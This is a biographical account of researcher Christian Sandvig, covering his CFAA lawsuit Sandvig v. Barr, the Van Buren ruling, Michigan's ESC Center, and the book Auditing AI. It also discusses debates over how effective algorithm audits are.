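The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed the suit on June 29, 2016. The plaintiffs were Sandvig, Karahalios, the computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, and First Look Media Works, which published the news site *The Intercept*. Sandvig sued as a private citizen, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Supreme Court ruling that limits hacking law supports UMSI researcher* (2021). The defendant was the Attorney General, so the case's name changed with the officeholder, from *Sandvig v. Lynch* to *Sandvig v. Sessions*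 and then *Sandvig v. Barr*.

That October, in one early result of the suit, the Justice Department released its 2014 guidelines on when to bring charges under the CFAA, as reported in The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016). The guidelines said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" when someone had merely broken a website's terms. The government still asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the researchers faced no real threat.

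Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed on that point in March 2018, because the department had never promised not to prosecute. He then read the law more narrowly than either side had. In his view, scraping a public page is only a faster way to record what anyone may look at, as a tape recorder is faster than taking notes. He treated a bot as a tool of the person who runs it. Sandvig and Karahalios's planned housing study was therefore legal under the CFAA, even though it would break websites' terms of service.

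This left one plan that Bates considered a violation. Mislove and Wilson wanted to know whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. They would invent job seekers, have them apply for invented jobs, and see how the sites ranked them. To keep real people from applying, they would label the jobs as fake, and they would delete everything afterward. Bates reasoned that an account opens parts of a site that other visitors can't see, so getting one with false information was a matter of access. But he thought that punishing harmless false statements might violate the First Amendment, so he let that claim continue. He dismissed the other claims, including those that the law was too vague and that it let companies write criminal law.

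From then on, the case still carried Sandvig's name but concerned other people's research. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that he didn't expect a prosecution over such a study but that it was not impossible. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to criminal charges. Northeastern University's *Supreme Court ruling clears path for researchers, journalists who test Facebook* quotes him as saying that some students had declined to join the research once they heard about the risk.

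In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on March 27, 2020, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia changed his mind about the accounts. He now held that a person breaks the law only by getting past a barrier that checks who the user is, such as a password. Someone who opens an account available to everybody and logs in with its password has not bypassed such a barrier. Bates noted that terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning that they are committing a crime. He also reasoned that enforcing them with criminal penalties would make every webmaster "his own legislature".

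Because the research was not a crime, Bates dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected it. The researchers could go ahead, but they had not won a constitutional right to do so. Bates also left open whether a company could withdraw a person's permission by sending a letter telling them to stop, and whether researchers could use a real company's details to get past a check on employers, as Wilson had once done on the job site CareerBuilder.

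The plaintiffs appealed although they had won. *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case history by their lawyers at the ACLU of DC, explains that the ruling was one judge's opinion and did not bar the government from prosecuting them.

A version of the housing study, "Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets", came out the same year. Joshua Asplund, Eslami, Hari Sundaram, Sandvig and Karahalios used sock puppets with browsing histories typical of different groups. They found that the number and type of housing ads differed by the user's apparent race, and that the properties recommended on real estate sites differed by apparent gender.

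### The definition of hacking

Sandvig writes on his home page that "we have successfully changed the definition of hacking". He bases this on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and also cites a Supreme Court decision of June 2021. The University of Michigan lab page makes the same claim, but dates the Court's decision to 2022 and says the Court affirmed the right of researchers and journalists to audit AI.

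The Supreme Court case concerned Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a license plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, such as a closed file or folder, not by looking at something open to them for a bad reason. The dissenters compared Van Buren's search to trespass on land, where permission to enter for one purpose doesn't cover another.

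Sandvig told his school that the Court had now decided the issue at the heart of his own case, which is mostly right. The law professor Orin Kerr, who had long argued for a narrow reading of the CFAA, drew a similar conclusion. The Court's test is whether a gate is up or down, and Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, takes this to mean that breaking terms of service is not a crime. But in a footnote the Court declined to say whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, predicts that judges will rarely if ever find that terms of service alone close a gate, since hardly anyone would notice one in the seventeenth paragraph of a legal document.

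The ACLU filed a brief for the researchers and several organizations, and Northeastern University reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett cited it in the majority opinion. The ACLU of DC says that the Court mentioned their case as an example. Other people have a stronger claim to the legal idea. Barrett cited Kerr's work five times, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, and Bates had already relied on Kerr for his password test in 2020. Three federal appeals courts had also adopted the narrow reading before Sandvig sued. He and his colleagues gave judges a good example of what the broad reading would forbid, a smaller contribution than changing the definition.

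The Justice Department's policy, announced in May 2022 to replace the 2014 guidelines, is better evidence for the claim. Under it, prosecutors may no longer bring a case only because someone broke the terms of a public website. The full text, in the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, gives "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" as an example of conduct that is not enough for a charge. The two studies in the lawsuit were about hiring and housing, so the case very probably influenced the wording. But the policy doesn't name the researchers or cite their work, so it doesn't fully support Sandvig's statement that the department acted "based on our research."

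The policy gives researchers no rights they could enforce in court, and the department can rewrite it, though the 2022 text was still in place in May 2026. Its instruction not to charge good-faith security research covers people who look for security flaws, not discrimination. The department will also treat a user as unauthorized once a company has clearly told them in writing to stay away, so a company that learns of an audit could bring back much of the risk by sending such a letter. Ohm defends giving letters this force because a letter is at least as clear a warning as a password. But a company that sends one to an auditor may have something to hide.

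Companies can still sue under the CFAA because the policy does not affect civil claims, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out. Breaking a website's terms may also be a breach of contract. In late 2022, a federal court in California found that hiQ Labs, a data company that had scraped LinkedIn, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, even though an appeals court had earlier sided with hiQ on the CFAA. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Comments on Supreme Court Decision in Van Buren* welcomed the 2021 *Van Buren* ruling but asked Congress to create a safe harbor for researchers and journalists.

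A company may be able to stop research without going to court. In August 2021, two months after the Supreme Court ruled, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers.

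## The Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing and the book Auditing AI, 2019–2026

While the lawsuit was still in court, Sandvig helped start a research center at Michigan. The Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing (ESC, pronounced "escape") began running quietly in March 2019 and opened to the public on January 24, 2020. Sandvig was the director, and Silvia Lindtner was the associate director. Lindtner studies technology and its politics through long fieldwork in China, and in 2020 she published *Prototype Nation*, a book on Chinese innovation.

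Researchers across the university had already discussed these problems informally, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *New U-M research center to focus on ethical, equitable practices in computing* (2020). The school, the Center for Political Studies, and the Department of Communication and Media sponsor ESC. The founding group also included people from art and design, music, and architecture.

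The ESC Center is named after the escape key, which engineers added so that users could interrupt a program that was producing unwanted results, as the center's mission statement explains. The center wants to intervene in the same way when computing reproduces "inequality, exclusion, corruption, deception, racism, or sexism". It calls itself a collective of scholars committed to feminist and justice-focused approaches. A company that dislikes an audit could use this description to call the auditors biased. The best protection against that charge is to publish a method that people with different politics can repeat.

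The opening event had two panels, according to the program in the ESC Center's *ESC PLAN*. Sandvig moderated the one called "Accountable Technology — An Oxymoron?". His panelists included Julia Angwin, who founded the investigative news site The Markup, and Jen Gennai, who led the Google group responsible for applying the company's AI principles.

In the spring of 2019, Google had announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it within two weeks. Many companies were then using what Sandvig called nominal conversations about ethics to improve their products' image. According to Government Technology's *University of Michigan Showcases New AI Ethics Center*, he said ESC had no interest in "ethics-washing". He wanted universities to treat research on ethics and justice as a normal and central part of developing technology and training students. Lindtner added that a public university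 was well placed to work with the wider public, policy experts and social movements.

Sandvig was milder in an interview with The Michigan Daily, the student newspaper. He said computers had become good at things nobody expected, but people were often rushing them into use without much thought about the consequences. He also noticed that some students were now stopping to think before taking a job at Facebook, which he thought nobody would have turned down five years earlier.

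Sandvig described the center's agenda as "grassroots and bottom up", with no fixed list of priorities, and its early projects varied. Sophia Brueckner, an artist and former Google engineer, used science fiction to get people thinking about the future they wanted and built prototypes from their ideas. An undergraduate was working on ways to audit algorithms for bias by race, income or sex. Sandvig and a group of students had earlier tried to work out why Facebook offered a rainbow "pride" reaction to only some of its users in June 2017. He suspected that Facebook was profiling people's support for homosexuality, "probably algorithmically". Users who saw the rainbow could not tell whether it came from such a profile or from something simpler, such as their location.

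The leadership changed within the next three years. Sandvig signed himself "Co-Director" in *"Platform" fellowships at the Institute for Advanced Study*, a call for applications that closed on October 15, 2022. The School of Information's directory still lists him as co-director. *Silvia M. Lindtner*, a page from Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, lists Lindtner as the director, while some of Sandvig's biographies give him the same title. Most likely the two share the post and some of the pages omit the "co-".

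### Project Green Light

ESC's teaching material on police cameras in Detroit is a good example of its work. Under Project Green Light, which began in 2016, businesses pay to have the police monitor their cameras, including indoor ones, in real time. In return they get a flashing green light to display and a faster police response.

Sandvig built a lesson on the system for his online course on data science ethics. In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, he released it for anyone to use, in the Social Media Collective blog post mentioned earlier. It has videos, readings, discussion questions and suggested assignments, and Sandvig thought it would suit courses from computer science to urban planning. Tawana Petty, who directed a data justice program at a community technology group in Detroit, gave an interview for it. The lesson was part of "Emergency ESC", an initiative in which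 the center offered to collect and share similar material from instructors anywhere.

The day before the post, the county prosecutor had apologized to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested that January after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Williams's case was the first known of its kind in the United States. Sandvig added the apology to the readings.

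The case supports only part of the lesson. The police had searched for a match to a still image from a shop's security video, and the software matched it to the wrong person. More accurate software might have prevented the arrest. But the lesson is mostly about constant monitoring, which more accurate software would make more powerful. Sandvig presented it only as an allegation that the police had used facial recognition on people who were not suspects and had turned the system on peaceful protesters. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on the basis of a facial recognition match alone, but the settlement left the cameras in place.

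### A year in Princeton

Sandvig spent 2023–24 as a visiting professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. He was there to help run a year of research on the theme "Platform" with Alondra Nelson and Lisa Nakamura. Nelson, a sociologist at the institute, had led the White House science office for part of 2022, while it was drafting its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nakamura, a Michigan colleague who writes about race and digital media, had co-edited the book that included Sandvig's chapter on tribal internet service.

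The call for applications defined a platform broadly, as an infrastructure that makes some social, economic and political actions possible and constrains others. Sandvig and three co-authors had argued earlier, in "Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook", that platforms and infrastructures were converging. Platforms such as Facebook had become so widespread and hard to avoid that they resembled infrastructure, while older public infrastructures were breaking up into services that worked like platforms. If they are right, the old questions about the telephone company, such as whom it must serve and on what terms, also apply to a search engine.

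The scholars who came to Princeton disagreed about what a platform was, judging by the short statements in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Profiling PLATFORM*. David Nieborg used the word for a specific economic arrangement in which other businesses come to depend on companies like Google, and he warned that not every technology company is a platform. Kriti Kapila applied it to a government program, India's biometric identity system. Malte Ziewitz was more interested in the people who have to live with platforms, such as yoga mat sellers who struggle every day to stay visible in Google's results. A term this broad helps bring people together but is less useful to a legislator, who has to say which companies a rule applies to.

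Sandvig also joined a panel on global standards for AI auditing at the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organization based in Switzerland. The panel reported on AI audits in 2024. The group that wrote *Auditing AI* met in Princeton the same year.

### From audits of discrimination to audits of AI

By then Sandvig and his collaborators had widened their idea of an audit beyond discrimination, the subject of the 2014 paper. Their 2021 monograph *Auditing Algorithms*, which Danaë Metaxa led, covers any attempt to infer from the outside how a system works and compare it with a legal or social standard.

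Metaxa's class slides at Penn HCI illustrate the difference with a popular rumor that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low. Such pricing wouldn't be discrimination in the usual sense, but people would want to know about it. The monograph's method begins with choosing an attribute that might make a difference (here, battery level), a topic (ride prices) and a platform (Uber). A researcher could then request the same ride at the same moment from two phones, one with a nearly empty battery and one with a full battery, and repeat this many times, because prices change by the minute. The researcher would also need to swap the phones' accounts, in case Uber was responding to a customer's history. Other decisions are how long to collect data, how to analyze it, whom to tell and what legal and ethical limits apply.

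*Auditing AI* brought the method to general readers. MIT Press published it on April 21, 2026, and it is free to read online. Its eleven authors call themselves the Marquand House Collective, after the house in Princeton where they met. Matias (2026), one of the eleven, writes in the post *Book* that Sandvig convened them. The ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released* says that ESC commissioned the work.

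Several of the eleven had worked with Sandvig for years. Karahalios and Motahhare Eslami had co-written the Facebook study with him, and Esha Bhandari, a lawyer at the ACLU, had represented him in his lawsuit. The others were Nelson, Metaxa, the historian of science Marc Aidinoff, the journalist Ellery Roberts Biddle, and the computing researchers Lena Armstrong, J. Nathan Matias and Kristen Vaccaro. Funding for the book came from ESC, Nelson's lab at the institute, the MacArthur Foundation and the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab. IBM sells AI systems, so some of the money for a book about outside scrutiny came from industry.

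The collective defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system, as quoted by Diakopoulos (2026) in *Auditing AI Behavior*. An audit needs a standard as well as a test. A list of embarrassing chatbot answers wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't show how often the chatbot fails or what it should have said. The definition also covers a company's own claims. If a vendor says its hiring software finds the best candidates, an auditor can check that claim even where no law applies.

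A recent study from Metaxa's lab, described in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), applies the method to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers recorded each US state's abortion law, including limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions for sexual assault. They then asked the chatbots many questions that real people might ask and compared thousands of answers with the law. On average, about 78 percent were accurate. Accuracy ranged from 99 percent in Vermont, which has fewer restrictions, to 44 percent in North Dakota, which has more, so the chatbots were least reliable where a mistake could do the most harm. The team could measure this without the companies' help because the law is public, but auditing a system is much harder when the right answer is in dispute.

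One of the book's main examples is Life Years From Transplant (LYFT), a formula for deciding who should be first in line for a donated kidney. It estimated how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. Cathy Davidson, a scholar of technology and education, describes the case in a review for HASTAC, *Auditing AI* (2026). An audit measured how the formula would affect patients of different ages, genders, races and regions, and found disparities. Older patients have fewer years to gain, so a formula that maximizes years tends to rank them lower. The findings led to an argument about who deserves the chance to live longer.

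It is safer to say that the audit made the choice visible than to say, as Davidson does, that it made the system fairer. The allocation rules that took effect in 2014 left LYFT out and used a simpler estimate of survival, mainly to match the best fifth of kidneys with the patients likely to live longest. Measurement cannot decide whether that is fairer, because the answer depends on how one weighs an older patient's claim against a younger patient's extra years.

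The book also discusses SABRE, the airline reservation system from the 2014 paper. Metaxa calls the rival airlines' collection of evidence against it one of the earliest known AI audits. Calling a 1960s booking system "AI" stretches the term, but the example supports the authors' view that the problem is older than chatbots and that regulators have dealt with it before.

More than half of the book is about what to do with an audit's results. Metaxa wants people to ask for audit reports before they sign a contract for an AI product, and gives an example of why they might need to know they can ask. A human rights lawyer was negotiating a settlement with a large social media company over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The company told him that it could neither reduce the bias nor track any improvement. Metaxa told him that the company could do both, and which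 evaluations to ask for.

Metaxa and the other authors also hope governments will make companies cooperate. A company under a financial audit has to open its books, while AI auditors mostly work from outside and without permission. Metaxa would like the law to require public audits wherever the stakes of using AI are high.

Davidson loved the book and found it the most practical of the about 40 books on AI on her shelf, largely because it explains each step patiently and avoids both hype and panic. ESC quotes her at length in its publicity. The French writer Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, also found the book clear and accessible, but thought it would frustrate readers who already knew the subject, because it aims to widen the audience for these questions and offers less to people already critical of AI.

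### The case against relying on audits

Guillaud's larger worry is that audits could become the only tool for regulating AI and become less effective the more they are used. He argues that they are already the main tool almost everywhere.

New York City shows how this could happen. Since 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Very few did, according to the Penn HCI slides, which draw on a 2025 study by Metaxa's group. Many of the published audits lacked important demographic data or used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some reported violations of the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's is a warning sign. Nobody enforced the law. Employers arrange these audits themselves, so the failure is better evidence of weak laws than of flaws in the independent testing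 that Sandvig went to court to protect. But a politician can point to either kind of audit and say that the problem is being handled.

Another objection is that an audit may test the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs instead of medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. With a better measure of need, the Black share of the patients selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm predicted costs well, so an audit that checked only its accuracy could have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors also to ask who set the system's goal, who gains from it and who can contest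 the results.

This is a sound objection to narrow audits, but the collective's approach can largely meet it. The researchers who exposed the health algorithm in 2019 were themselves auditing it, and they found the problem by comparing its scores with patients' actual health. The kidney case also concerned the system's goal. But both studies depended on patient records that no outsider could have collected with a bot, so they strengthen the authors' argument for compulsory access and show how much an auditor may miss without it.

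The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, credits audits with spurring campaigns against harmful AI, but objects that they put the burden of the work on the people with the fewest resources while industry leads the development of the methods. Sandvig's career supports the objection about burden. He and his colleagues needed the ACLU and almost four years in court to establish that one planned study was not a crime, and most people who suspect that a hiring program has rejected them unfairly have no such help.

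Audits sometimes lead to change. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well on women with darker skin. A follow-up study found that the companies the researchers had contacted had improved their systems, while others had not. The companies that made improvements could fix an embarrassing flaw without losing money. American Airlines, by contrast, was making money from SABRE's bias and stopped only when regulators intervened. According to the Penn HCI slides, only some audits lead to accountability. Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and journalism, takes much the same view in discussing the book. An audit produces information, but somebody else has to act on it. How much an audit achieves depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods.

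Matias compares AI to food in nineteenth-century New York, where buying groceries was risky because industrial food production had few safeguards. Making food trustworthy took several decades and required a popular movement, business innovation, government regulation and scientific advances. Testing was only part of this, and there is little reason to expect audits alone to do more for AI.

### Honors and unfinished books

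In 2023 the International Communication Association gave Sandvig its Outstanding Applied or Public Research Award for his work on redefining computer hacking, according to his biography at the International Panel on the Information Environment. His directory page at Michigan also lists the university's President's Award for Excellence in Public Engagement, his school's award for impact in diversity, equity and inclusion, and a research professorship at Michigan's Institute for the Humanities.

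Sandvig has yet to publish a book of his own on curation algorithms, the subject he has studied longest at Michigan. According to his page at the Institute for Advanced Study, he planned to work there on a book about the ethics and consequences of algorithmic filtering on online platforms. A book called *Corrupt Personalization*, after his 2014 blog post, has long been under contract, and his lab now lists another, *The Feed*, as forthcoming.
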